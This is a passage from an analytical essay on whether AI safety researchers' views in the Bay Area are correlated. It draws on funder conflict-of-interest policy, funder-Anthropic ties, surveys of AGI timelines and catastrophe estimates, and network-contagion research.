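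Both sides have a point, but they are partly addressing different questions. In so small a field, a grantmaker who knows the subject well is bound to know many of the applicants, so a complete ban on such grants would favour either ignorant grantmakers or unknown applicants. That justifies making the grants, but it has no bearing on whether to disclose the ties. Privacy is a good reason to withhold names, but a funder could publish how many of its grants each year involved a close friend, partner or former employer of the investigator, and what it did about each kind, without identifying anyone.

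Under the *Conflict of Interest Policy* of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships that could overlap with their grants and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, romantic partners, close friends, sources of financial support, previous employers, and mentors and mentees. The legal team then recommends a remedy. In a mild case, the investigator tells the people who approve the grant. In a more serious case, an independent reviewer may evaluate the proposal, or the investigator may have to withdraw from it altogether.

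The choice of remedy depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. This condition is practical, but it makes the rules weakest where people are most closely connected. If everyone who understands a narrow research topic has worked or lived with everyone else, no independent reviewer exists, and the funder has to rely on disclosure alone. The policy's list does not name housemates, though its catch-all for "any other interests" could include them. Someone reading the policy strictly could therefore disclose a mentor from ten years ago but not a current housemate.

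Coefficient now discourages its staff from sitting on the boards of non-profits, especially grantees, because a director's duty of loyalty can conflict with a grantmaker's job. It suggests that they act as observers or send detailed feedback instead. This is a marked change from 2017, when a main purpose of the grant to OpenAI was Karnofsky's seat on its board. Open Philanthropy's online policy summary had no section on boards in August 2025, so the public rule is recent.

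These rules are meant to prevent favouritism, and they may do that well. They do much less to keep people's opinions independent. An investigator who withdraws from a friend's application no longer influences that decision, but she still discusses AI timelines with the friend over dinner, and the colleague who takes over the application may have taken part in the same conversations.

### From funder to AI company

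Several of the people in the 2017 disclosure are now connected through Anthropic. The Amodei siblings were among the former OpenAI staff who founded it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, Dario Amodei is chief executive and a board member, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, but a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board.

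Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. He has publicly disclosed his marriage to Daniela Amodei and the financial interest it gives him in Anthropic and OpenAI. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he was hired to help craft Anthropic's safety strategy and that a spokesperson described the job as a technical staff position. Joe Carlsmith also moved from the field's largest funder to Anthropic later that year. Both had helped form the funder's views on AI risk, and Anthropic is one of the companies whose risks the field studies.

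Coefficient's founders and donors, Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also had a stake in Anthropic. It came from an early investment by Moskovitz that was separate from Open Philanthropy's grants. Pollard reported that, according to a spokesperson, the couple moved the stake to a non-profit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. The move dealt with personal gain, but the non-profit still has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

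Charities also own shares in Anthropic, and Dario Amodei votes the shares of two of them, Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The overlap Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 was therefore more than a temporary housing arrangement. The housing link was the easiest to end, but the family and professional links have lasted nearly a decade. None of these ties shows that anyone has changed their mind about alignment because of a marriage, a job or a shareholding.

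### One large funder, and soon many donors

Funding has long been more concentrated than housing, friendship or work. Pace named two funders when he listed the signs of good standing for admission to the Lightcone Offices. One of them collapsed before the offices closed, which left Open Philanthropy as by far the largest funder. Under its two names, it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard, although that sum also covers global health, animal welfare and the EA community. Its AI safety grants are a fraction of the total but still dominate a small field.

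Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 could change this quickly. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reported that about half of the company's staff take part in a programme for donating their shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. By one estimate, employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add another $53 billion or so at $95 a share. The total is about nine times what Coefficient and its predecessor have directed in twelve years. Anthropic has some 5,300 employees, so the pledges average nearly $9 million per participant before the match, though early employees probably account for most of the pledged stock.

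Little of this money has moved yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the funds in which donors often place shares have no deadline for passing them on to working charities. The founders' separate promise to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, is not legally binding. Not all of the money will go to AI safety. Pollard spoke to charities that work on extreme poverty and wild animal welfare and hope to receive some of it, and Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said he did not expect his organisation to be overwhelmingly dominant in future.

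If even a few per cent reaches safety research, a researcher whom Coefficient turns down could approach any of several hundred wealthy engineers, and the field would depend less on a single funder. But these engineers would not be fully independent sources of money, because they work for the same company and the value of their gifts depends on its share price, which swung by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

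Grantees are also more likely to know the new donors already than to know a foundation's staff. Many safety researchers have friends, former colleagues or former housemates at Anthropic. Coefficient's staff must list such relationships for their legal team before recommending a grant, but that policy does not apply to an engineer who gives her own shares to a friend's non-profit.

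## What it means for views to be correlated, and how far they are

People who call the community's beliefs correlated may mean that its members agree, that members who hold one opinion tend to hold certain others, or that members change their minds together. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

### Agreement, packages and shifts

Suppose three housemates in Berkeley expect AGI in 2029, 2030 and 2031, and three people in another house expect it in 2039, 2040 and 2041. Housemates differ by at most two years, but the averages of the two houses differ by ten, so one person's answer is a good guide to her housemates' answers. The second premise, that views are correlated, describes this kind of pattern. People can agree on a question without their views being correlated in this way. If the people in the other house had also said 2029, 2030 and 2031, the first three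 would agree as closely as before, but knowing where someone lived would no longer help predict her answer.

Views on two questions are correlated when a person's answer to one helps predict their answer to the other. Suppose four people expect AGI in 2028, 2030, 2035 and 2045, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60%, 50%, 20% and 10% respectively. They disagree widely on both questions, but the correlation between their answers is about −0.92, on a scale from −1 to 1, because those who expect AGI later give lower risks.

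Views shift together when people revise them in the same direction at about the same time. For example, three people might in January expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2050. If by December they expect it in 2027, 2037 and 2047, each forecast has moved three years earlier, but they still disagree as much as before. Either a persuasive friend or a surprising new model could produce this shift.

### Shared opinions and shared mistakes

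People can agree because they are all right or because they share a mistake. Ten people who separately count the chairs in a room will mostly report the same number, but if a curtain hides two of the chairs, that number will be wrong. Errors are correlated when several people tend to err in the same direction, and a consensus can then deserve less weight than its size suggests. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025) argue in *How wise is the crowd* that agreement is a sign of accuracy under a wide range of conditions, provided that people make their estimates independently and without bias. The suspicion about Berkeley's rationalists and AI safety researchers is that their estimates don't meet that requirement.

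Experts in other fields often make highly correlated judgements. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly page sales from the same five pieces of information. The correlation between two people's forecasts averaged 0.60. The paper also cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Such correlations can be high partly because accurate judgements all follow the truth, so they do not by themselves show that experts share mistakes.

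Researchers' views can be correlated even if they have never had any contact. In the model Broomell and Budescu use, each expert takes a weighted average of the available evidence, with some random error added. Suppose two researchers estimate timelines from benchmark scores and from spending on computing power, and these two kinds of evidence vary independently and by the same amount. One researcher gives benchmarks two thirds of the weight and the other gives them one third. With no random error, their estimates would have a correlation of 0.8 as the evidence changed. Misleading benchmarks would also throw off both estimates.

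### How many independent opinions a group is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information a group loses when its members' errors are correlated. One way to picture the result is to split each person's error into a shared part and an individual part. Averaging many estimates shrinks the individual part, since some people's errors are too high and others' too low, but leaves the shared part unchanged.

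Let n people be equally reliable, let σ² be the variance of each person's error, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m people with independent errors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Fifty people with ρ = 0.3 are about as informative as 3.2 independent people, and fifty with ρ = 0.1 are about as informative as 8.5. This equivalent number, m, never exceeds 1/ρ however large the group becomes, so its limit is 3.3 when ρ = 0.3 and 10 when ρ = 0.1. The whole AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, and with ρ = 0.3, polling all of them would be barely more informative than polling fifty. Four equally reliable outsiders with independent errors would be more informative than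 either poll. Broomell and Budescu cite Hogarth's related finding that adding an adviser who differs from the others can be better than adding the most accurate one available.

The formula makes the strong assumptions that everyone is equally reliable, that every pair has the same correlation, and that errors average out to zero over many questions. If everyone's timelines are always five years too short, for instance, averaging more of them will not reveal the error. Clemen and Winkler focused on normally distributed errors, which they thought a reasonable approximation in many practical cases. That approximation suits estimates of a date better than probabilities of extinction, many of which are close to zero. It does not apply to a choice such as whether to work at an AI company, because the answers are not numbers.

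Nobody appears to have measured ρ for AI safety researchers, in the Bay Area or anywhere else, so 0.3 and 0.1 are only illustrations. Measuring it requires questions whose answers are known. Researchers who study expert judgement record whether each person's estimate was too high or too low on each question, then calculate how often two people missed in the same direction. Someone could do this for forecasts of AI benchmark scores, which resolve within about a year. But people who make similar mistakes about benchmarks may not do so about alignment, and nobody can yet score forecasts about the year 2100.

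### Close on timelines, far apart on risk

Surveys can still show how far people agree. The most useful recent one covers attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field. The organisers polled them in February 2026, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and asked about the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

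Four other samples help to put those answers in context. One is a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Another is the LessWrong census, which a volunteer runs most winters. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes a group of forecasters, most of them with at most a few years' experience in AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports what the audience at a Harvard event thought before it began.

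| Sample | When they expect advanced AI | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 (2,778 people, of whom 1,321 answered this question on risk) | Middle half of answers: about 2045 to after 2120 | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| LessWrong census, winter 2024–25 (279 people) | Median 2040, middle half 2032 to 2060 | Median 30%, middle half 10% to 65%, for any global catastrophe |
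| Forecasters of AI progress in 2025 | Half expected it by 2030, 90% by 2040 | Three quarters gave more than 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, over two years after the 2023 survey | Not reported | Mean 50.5% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 (59 people) | Median 2033, middle half 2031 to 2036 | Median 25%, middle half 14% to 50% |

The summit attendees agree closely on timelines. The middle half of their dates spans five years, compared with at least 75 for the AI researchers. The researchers answered more than two years earlier, and their question was about automating every task or occupation, which is a harder standard to meet. LessWrong users had the "singularity" in mind, which is even vaguer. These differences explain some of the gap, but probably not as much as 70 years.

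People can be unsure individually even when their best guesses are close together. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 10% chance of superintelligent AI by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2195. If many people at the summit were that unsure, the closeness of their best guesses is somewhat surprising. Their guesses would probably have varied more if they had judged such weak evidence independently, so they may have been relying on shared forecasts and arguments.

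Summit attendees agree much less about risk. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more. AI researchers' answers are concentrated at the low end, with half of those surveyed in 2023 giving 5% or less. The average summit attendee is far more worried than the average AI researcher, but knowing that someone attended doesn't help much in guessing whether they put the risk at 15% or 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found wide disagreement in its 2022 tournament among subject experts and generalist forecasters with strong records. Their estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from below one in a million to 37%, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end and seven people who said exactly zero.

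High concern also extends beyond the field's leaders. The Harvard audience gave a higher average than the summit did, but the comparison is loose because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the organisers had changed the wording of the question, and people picked a range instead of naming a figure.

The summit attendees were also a selected group, since people who think AI is harmless are unlikely to be invited to a meeting about existential risk. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their views, sent them memos by prominent members of the same circle, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and had thought about these questions long before the summit. If so, the memos had less influence on the poll results, but the choice of whom to invite still affected them.

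### The missing Bay Area sample

None of these samples comes from the Bay Area. The summit results don't include where attendees live. The 2023 LessWrong census asked whether people had been to the in-person LessWrong community in California, and 392 of the 475 who answered had not, while 40 had spent months or years there. An analyst with the individual answers could compare the timelines of those 40 with everyone else's. This would be a simple first test of the second premise, but a rough one because the group is so small.

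Insiders disagree about which opinions are particular to the Bay Area. In 2022 someone published a list of beliefs that influential effective altruists supposedly took for granted, including the priority of making AI go well. A reader in Oxford thought the list described Berkeley and that people in other hubs would have written a different one. Another reader, who had lived mostly in Oxford and London, recognised nearly everything on it.

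### Whether the opinions come in packages

The most detailed evidence on which views go together comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, that future AI would have no goals of its own and that humans could always switch it off. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

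Views on difficulty and strategy were correlated in this survey. Respondents who thought developers should build AGI soon rated their agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who thought nobody should ever build it averaged 1.8. Field calls these preferences "timelines", but they are views on strategy because they concern when AGI should arrive, not when it will.

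Beliefs in the same cluster may be only weakly correlated. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. People's views also varied with what they knew about AI safety. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that humans can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This may be because learning about the field makes people more worried, or because worried people read more about it.

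Field's survey is weaker evidence about safety researchers than about AI experts in general. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people at most, and most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge, England. Their published averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. When asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement, while academics averaged 3.27.

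At the summit, attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, with a correlation of −0.25, though in a sample of 59 a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Those who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards spending more of the community's resources on the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Only 15% of respondents named technical safety research among the areas that most needed more resources, and more named policy and advocacy.

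The correlation could be weak among leaders at the summit but strong in the wider field, because the summit left out most people at the unworried end. In a hypothetical example, four worried people give dates of 2029 or 2031 and risks of 50% or 70%, while four calmer people give dates of 2044 or 2046 and risks of 10% or 30%, with one person for each combination. Dates and risk estimates are uncorrelated within each group, but across all eight people the correlation is −0.89.

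There is less evidence that views shift together, because none of these surveys followed the same people over several years. The median date for the singularity in the LessWrong census was 2040 in both 2023 and 2024, which gives no sign of a collective shift, though many of the respondents were different people. Field also had participants rate all nine statements before and after reading a short passage about AI. Their ratings barely changed, whether the passage was a vivid warning or an ordinary news story, but five minutes of reading is a much weaker influence than years of socializing.

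### Disagreements that have lasted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have argued in public for years about how hard alignment is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's probability of an AI catastrophe as almost 100% and Christiano's as about 50%. Yudkowsky thinks the first attempt to align a superintelligent AI has to succeed, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Christiano has expected AI to improve more gradually, which would let researchers learn from failures in weaker systems and use those systems to help align later ones.

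Christiano and Yudkowsky belong to the same community. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, whose people shared the Constellation office with people from MIRI in 2022. Yet each man's estimate is closer to that of someone with far fewer ties to Berkeley than to the other's. In the same list, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who is based in Toronto, is at about 50% with Christiano, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist in Kentucky, is near 100% with Yudkowsky. The list includes only famous people who happened to give a number in public, and they may not all have had the same catastrophe in mind. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that sharing a community makes people's conclusions converge.

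Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement doesn't show that their errors are independent. If the true risk were closer to 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave in 2023, both of their estimates would be far too high, and their long argument over the difference between 50% and 99% would have distracted attention from the mistake they shared. If the risk were very high, the AI researchers' errors would be the correlated ones. People who disagree publicly haven't simply copied each other's conclusions, but they may still have taken the same assumptions for granted.

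Disagreements over strategy have also lasted, including over whether safety-minded people should work at AI companies, as Carlsmith chose to do. Before the 2026 summit, some attendees wrote memos arguing that alignment may be solvable and that developers had already reduced some worrying behaviour. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable systems. Attendees also disagreed about whether using AI to automate alignment research is a real plan or just a hope. One survey respondent wanted a pause in AI development to be its own category, with the highest priority. Another complained that most safety fellowships work as internships for the AI companies, while accepting that this was fine as far as it went.

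### Scenes with their own packages

The community contains several smaller scenes, which may explain both the agreement and the disagreement. In 2025 an observer who found views on AGI "suspiciously correlated" praised Epoch AI for developing its own culture. People around Epoch tended to have long timelines, feel optimistic about alignment, worry about overregulation and take an interest in rights for AI systems. The observer contrasted them with two other scenes. People around MIRI and LessWrong gave catastrophe a high probability and tried to pause or stop AI development. Those around Constellation, Redwood Research and Anthropic favoured practical safety techniques and cooperation with AI companies.

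If this is accurate, the second premise is truer of each scene than of the community as a whole. Someone who knows only that a researcher belongs to the Bay Area's AI safety community can guess that she takes the risks seriously. Knowing that she also works at MIRI would allow a fair guess about her timelines, her view of alignment and her preferred strategy. The summit data fit this reading only loosely, because the published results do not sort respondents by scene. A critic listed five scenes outside the circle that the summit drew on, and an attendee who replied thought that about two and a half of them had been decently represented.

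Readers of the observer's post also disputed the boundaries between the scenes. They objected that Anthropic's staff as a whole worry much less about misalignment than people at Constellation do, and that Google DeepMind's safety researchers are closer to Constellation than Anthropic's safety researchers are. One suspected that opinions vary more within the DeepMind and Constellation groups than between them. Another pointed out that the ideas in Epoch's package were not new, and that Epoch's staff had mostly taken new positions on questions first raised around MIRI and LessWrong. The scenes may therefore reach different answers and still share blind spots about which questions matter.

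How much that matters depends on the correlation between scenes. Suppose fifty people belong to five scenes of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each scene. If errors in different scenes were independent, the fifty would be worth 13.5 independent people, compared with 3.2 if they all came from one scene. If the correlation between scenes were 0.1, they would be worth about 6.5. Five people, one from each scene, would then be worth about 3.6, more than fifty people from a single scene.

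## How overlapping ties help or hinder the spread of an idea

In the models and field studies described here, overlapping ties can either speed up or slow down the spread of an idea, though critics of the Bay Area community tend to assume that more overlap makes beliefs spread faster. The effect depends largely on how many contacts a person needs before taking the idea up.

### One contact or several

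A simple contagion can pass to someone through a single contact, while a complex contagion requires several reinforcing contacts before a person adopts it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) gives the score of a football match as an example of a simple contagion, since someone who hears it from one friend can repeat it without checking with another. People usually want to hear from more than one person before they join a strike or adopt an unproven technology.

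Centola and Macy suggested four reasons why one source may not be enough to spread an idea or behavior. Some actions pay off only if others join in. A surprising story is easier to believe when several people tell it. People are more willing to see a cause as legitimate when their close friends support it. Emotions also build up in gatherings. Hearing the same story from several people and having the support of close friends would both matter to a researcher who is thinking of dropping out of a PhD because she expects AGI within five years.

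The same idea can be a simple contagion for one person and a complex one for another. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?* (Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues, 2025), 399 people decided whether to adopt a series of imaginary products. Those who adopted a product drew from an urn of 40 balls and earned 300 points for a blue ball or nothing for an orange one. Those who declined earned a guaranteed 100 points. Participants said whether they would adopt if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did. When they could see every ball and 90% were blue, adopters needed 0.3 adopting peers on average. When the researchers hid the colours of half the balls, adopters needed about 1.6. The share of people who needed at most one peer fell from 83% to 36%, but it didn't reach zero for any product.

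Judging whether AI timelines are short is probably more like judging the half-hidden urn, because nobody can inspect most of the evidence. If so, many people would want reinforcement before acting on short timelines, but a minority would act after one conversation. The analogy is loose, since the participants' friendships and jobs didn't depend on their answers.

### Two ties to one friend, or one tie to each of two

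Chandrasekhar and colleagues, whose village data showed how far layers overlap, also proved theorems about how overlap affects both kinds of contagion. They compared people with the same number of ties. For example, one researcher might live and work with the same friend, while another lives with one friend and works with another.

Suppose that 10% of people hold an idea, and that each tie to someone who holds it delivers a message with probability 0.5. A friend who is both housemate and colleague has two ties, so the probability that she holds the idea and delivers at least one message is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.075. Each of two separate friends with one tie delivers a message with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.

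| Probability of receiving | Two ties to one friend | One tie to each of two friends |
|---|---|---|
| At least one message | 0.075 | 0.0975 |
| Two messages | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

The expected number of messages is 0.1 in both columns. Messages from a single friend more often come in pairs, and in a simple contagion the second message has no effect. Chandrasekhar and colleagues proved that overlap therefore slows simple contagion, both for an individual and across a population in which people can drop an idea and later pick it up again.

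Friends who avoid repeating themselves are an exception. If the housemate always mentions the idea exactly once, either at home or at work, she delivers the message with probability 0.1, slightly higher than the probability for two separate friends.

If two housemates become colleagues and keep all their other ties, the chance that one gets the idea from the other rises from 0.05 to 0.075, so hiring a housemate increases her influence. Overlap slows the idea's spread only in comparison with having a new colleague from somewhere else.

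### When one message is not enough

Now suppose that the researcher needs two messages before she accepts the idea. Let b be the probability that other people have already given her one, and assume that otherwise she has none. Her chance of accepting it is then

b × (chance of at least one new message) + (1 − b) × (chance of two new messages).

While the idea is rare, she has probably heard nothing yet. With b = 0.1 and p = 0.1, two ties to one friend give 0.1 × 0.075 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.030, and ties to two friends give 0.1 × 0.0975 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.012. Overlap more than doubles her chance because one convinced friend can supply both messages, whereas two separate friends would both have to be convinced.

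Once the idea is common, she has probably heard it from someone and needs only one more message. Her case is then close to simple contagion, and two separate friends are better than one. With b = 0.9 and p = 0.6, one friend gives 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.42, and two friends give 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.468.

In this example, the advantage of a single friend is p(1 − p)(1 − 2b)/4, which changes sign at b = 0.5 whatever the value of p. The idea's popularity can change the direction of the effect only by making people more likely to have heard one message already.

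The economists proved a more general version. Overlap helps a complex contagion when the idea is rare enough and each tie is unlikely enough to transmit it, and hinders it when the idea is common enough and each tie is likely enough to transmit it. In between, overlap can either help or hinder. Their simulations on the networks of the Indian villages, in which people needed two messages in the same period, showed the same reversal.

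These calculations assume that the two friends hold the idea independently of each other, that each tie transmits independently of the other, and that any earlier message is independent of both. The first assumption is doubtful for people who share a house or an office. If two friends always held the same view, they would deliver at least one message with probability 0.075 and two with probability 0.025, as a single friend would. So in a group where everyone talks to everyone, it may matter little whether a person's ties are to one member or several.

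Whether overlap helps a rare idea spread also depends on what counts as reinforcement. In the economists' model, a friend who raises an idea at dinner and again at the office supplies two messages. Centola and Macy defined complex contagion by the number of sources, so they would count her once. Under their definition, the chance of acceptance through one friend in the first example falls from 0.030 to 0.0075. This is below the 0.012 for two friends, so overlap no longer helps.

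Which count is right probably depends on why the person needs reinforcement. If she doubts that a claim is true, hearing it again from the same friend should add little. A second encounter of a different kind could add more, for instance if a housemate who talks about short timelines at home also turned down a five-year project at work because of them.

### Separate circles

If different people count as separate sources, it may also matter whether they know one another. In *Exercise contagion in a global social network*, Aral and Nicolaides tested three theories on data about running. Centola and Macy's theory is based on the number of different contacts who have taken up a behaviour, the second on the number of separate groups of contacts that contain at least one adopter, and the third on the number of friends two people have in common. According to *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes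 in Social Media* (2026), Aral and Nicolaides found that the number of separate groups explained the spread of running well, and that shared friends helped too.

A researcher whose three housemates are also her colleagues hears from only one group when all three tell her they expect AGI soon. If the same view came from a housemate, her old PhD supervisor and a friend at an unrelated company, she would hear it from three groups. Overlapping ties make her harder to persuade if people respond mainly to the number of separate groups, and easier to persuade if they respond mainly to contacts who share their friends. The running data give some support to both possibilities.

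Close-knit groups can also waste contacts on people who have already adopted an idea. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, compared clustered networks, in which a person's contacts tend to know each other, with randomly wired ones. In their model, people may adopt a behaviour after one contact but become more likely to do so once they have met enough adopters. Clustering makes it easier to reach that number, but even under the conditions most favourable to it, clustered networks did better by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the cases modelled. Clustering is a different property from overlap, but the Berkeley group houses and offices probably have both.

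### News of a prize in 68 villages

The best field evidence on overlap comes from an experiment in 68 of the Indian villages. Researchers told three or five randomly chosen people in each village about a promotion. Anyone who made a free call to a number and hung up would later get a visit and roll two dice for a cash prize or a mobile phone. The average prize was worth more than half a day's wage, and people did not reduce their own chances by telling their neighbours. The researchers received an average of fewer than nine calls per village, or about 4% of households.

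Chandrasekhar and colleagues analysed how the number of calls varied with the network position of the people who first heard the news. The advice network predicted the spread better than any other single layer, and adding other layers improved the prediction. Sharing a subcaste was the weakest single predictor. If Berkeley is similar, the most useful ties to map are those between researchers and the people they ask for advice.

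The economists then split the villages at the median multiplexing score, which measures how many layers people share with their contacts. Informing people who were one standard deviation better placed in the advice network brought in about 5.2 more calls per hundred households in villages with less overlap, but only about 1.3 more in villages with more overlap. That difference of 3.9 calls per hundred households was statistically significant (p = 0.022). When the people informed had an average position in that network, villages with more overlap also produced fewer calls, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.164).

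The clearest finding is that well-placed messengers achieved less where layers overlapped more. Unlike the choice of who heard first, the amount of overlap in a village was not random, so villages with more overlap may also have been poorer, more divided or less interested in prizes. The economists acknowledge that such differences could matter.

The experiment fits simple contagion, since one conversation is enough to learn about a free prize. It would also fit a complex contagion in which most people need few messages and the news has already spread widely. The researchers saw the calls but not the conversations, so they could not tell which kind of contagion occurred. The experiment also did not include a rare idea that needs reinforcement, so the claim that overlap helps such ideas depends on the theorems and simulations.

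### Close friends in Honduras

In *Multiplex Networks Provide Structural Pathways for Social Contagion in Rural Social Networks*, Shi, Airoldi and Christakis (2025) studied 110 isolated communities in western Honduras. Health workers visited randomly chosen households over 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and baby care. Before the visits began, researchers recorded eleven kinds of tie, including parents, siblings, closest friends, people who lent each other money and people who gave each other health advice.

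For each kind of tie, Shi and colleagues calculated how many pairs of villagers would lose their shortest connecting path without it. Removing closest-friend ties had the largest effect, leaving about 35% of connected pairs further apart or cut off from each other. Ties to people with whom villagers discussed private matters provided only about a ninth as many new paths, because they mostly linked people who also had other ties to each other.

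A friendship opened new paths when it connected a villager to someone they weren't already close to in another way. About 54% of closest-friend ties were the only recorded tie between the two people, partly because the survey told people not to name parents, partners or siblings as closest friends.

The researchers then estimated how much villagers' knowledge depended on these paths. Their largest estimate was for the lesson that young babies should not be given pacifiers known as chupones. Without the paths that closest friends opened, the predicted share of villagers who knew this would have been up to 1.16 percentage points lower, or about 179 people out of 15,398. When the researchers traced influence in the opposite direction, from the person who named a friend to the friend named, the estimate fell to 0.15 points. This difference is some evidence that similarity between friends does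 not alone explain the result, because its effect should appear in both directions.

The effect is small, and it comes from a statistical model rather than an experiment that removed friendships. Shi and colleagues say they did not try to isolate the causal effect of one kind of tie from the others. They also focused on three lessons that had already shown signs of spreading from person to person, so the average lesson probably spread less.

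Health knowledge depended on what people talked about as well as whom they could reach. Ties for giving health advice added about as many new paths between people as ties for spending free time together, but only the advice ties made a noticeable difference to health knowledge. Two Berkeley housemates may likewise talk mostly about rent and dinner. If so, a map of shared homes would overstate how much they exchange views on alignment.

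### From villages to Berkeley

News of a result is the closest Bay Area counterpart to news of a prize. A researcher who hears at lunch that a new model has passed a difficult test doesn't need a second source, or can check the claim in a minute. According to the theory, such news would travel faster if her lunch companions and her housemates were different people. In practice the difference is probably negligible, because she would see the same news online that afternoon.

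People are more likely to need reinforcement before accepting a conclusion that is strange or demands sacrifice. Changing career because of short timelines may mean giving up a salary, a field and the good opinion of former colleagues. If repeated conversations with one friend count as reinforcement, overlapping ties could help such a conclusion gain its first few followers in a house or an office, then slow its spread once it was common. That could help explain how small scenes come to share unusual sets of views. The same process would work equally well for a true idea that most people find strange, as concern about AI risk was when academics dismissed it as fringe.

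There is a little evidence about what leads people to such decisions. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of whom worked on the long-term future of humanity or were interested in doing so. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports what they credited with the largest increases in the good they expected to do. Roughly 40% of the credit went to organisations, 30% to direct contact with specific people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to meetup groups and discussion platforms. This mixture is compatible with complex contagion but doesn't establish it, because these are totals for the whole sample, and each respondent could have had only one decisive influence, which varied from person to person. As Rose pointed out, the survey also mostly left out people who met the same influences but didn't get involved.

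The village studies offer little evidence about how contested beliefs spread. The prize was real and the health advice came from trained workers, so villagers were spreading information that the researchers knew to be correct. A researcher in Berkeley may hear from one friend that AGI is three years away and from another that it is thirty. The theorems do not cover this, because in the model a person either has the idea or lacks it, and nobody spreads a rival idea. Most timelines are also estimates that people can adjust by a year or two, whereas a villager either called the phone number or didn't. Villagers inherited many of their ties from family and geography, while many researchers chose theirs, possibly because they already agreed.

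Shared reading causes a further problem. The Honduran villages were so isolated that nearly all face-to-face ties stayed within them, but Bay Area researchers read the same forums as people in London. A forum post can act as the first message for everyone at once, which in the worked example would raise b even if no friend had mentioned the idea. With b = 0.9 and only 10% of friends convinced, two ties to one friend give 0.070 and ties to two friends give 0.088. Overlap would then slow the spread of even a rare idea, if reading a post reinforces a belief as much as a conversation does.

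Forums also make it harder to tell which kind of contagion has taken place, or whether there was any. In *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view*, Andres, Ódor and colleagues (2024) simulated networks in which people could adopt a behaviour through simple contagion, through complex contagion or because of an outside source such as the news. When the researchers knew how easily each person adopted, they could use the times at which a person and their contacts had adopted to identify the correct mechanism 87% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Doing the same for beliefs about AI timelines would require a dated record of ties and views, and none appears to exist for the Bay Area.

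## Deference and repeated conversation

A researcher who expects AGI in 2040 may revise her estimate to 2037 after discussing it with others at lunch. The sources of their estimates determine whether her new one adds anything to what the group knows.

Deference means adopting another person's estimate because of who they are, without checking the reasons. An independent impression is the view a person would hold based on her own assessment, before adjusting for what others think. If she checks a colleague's argument and it convinces her, her new view is still an independent impression.

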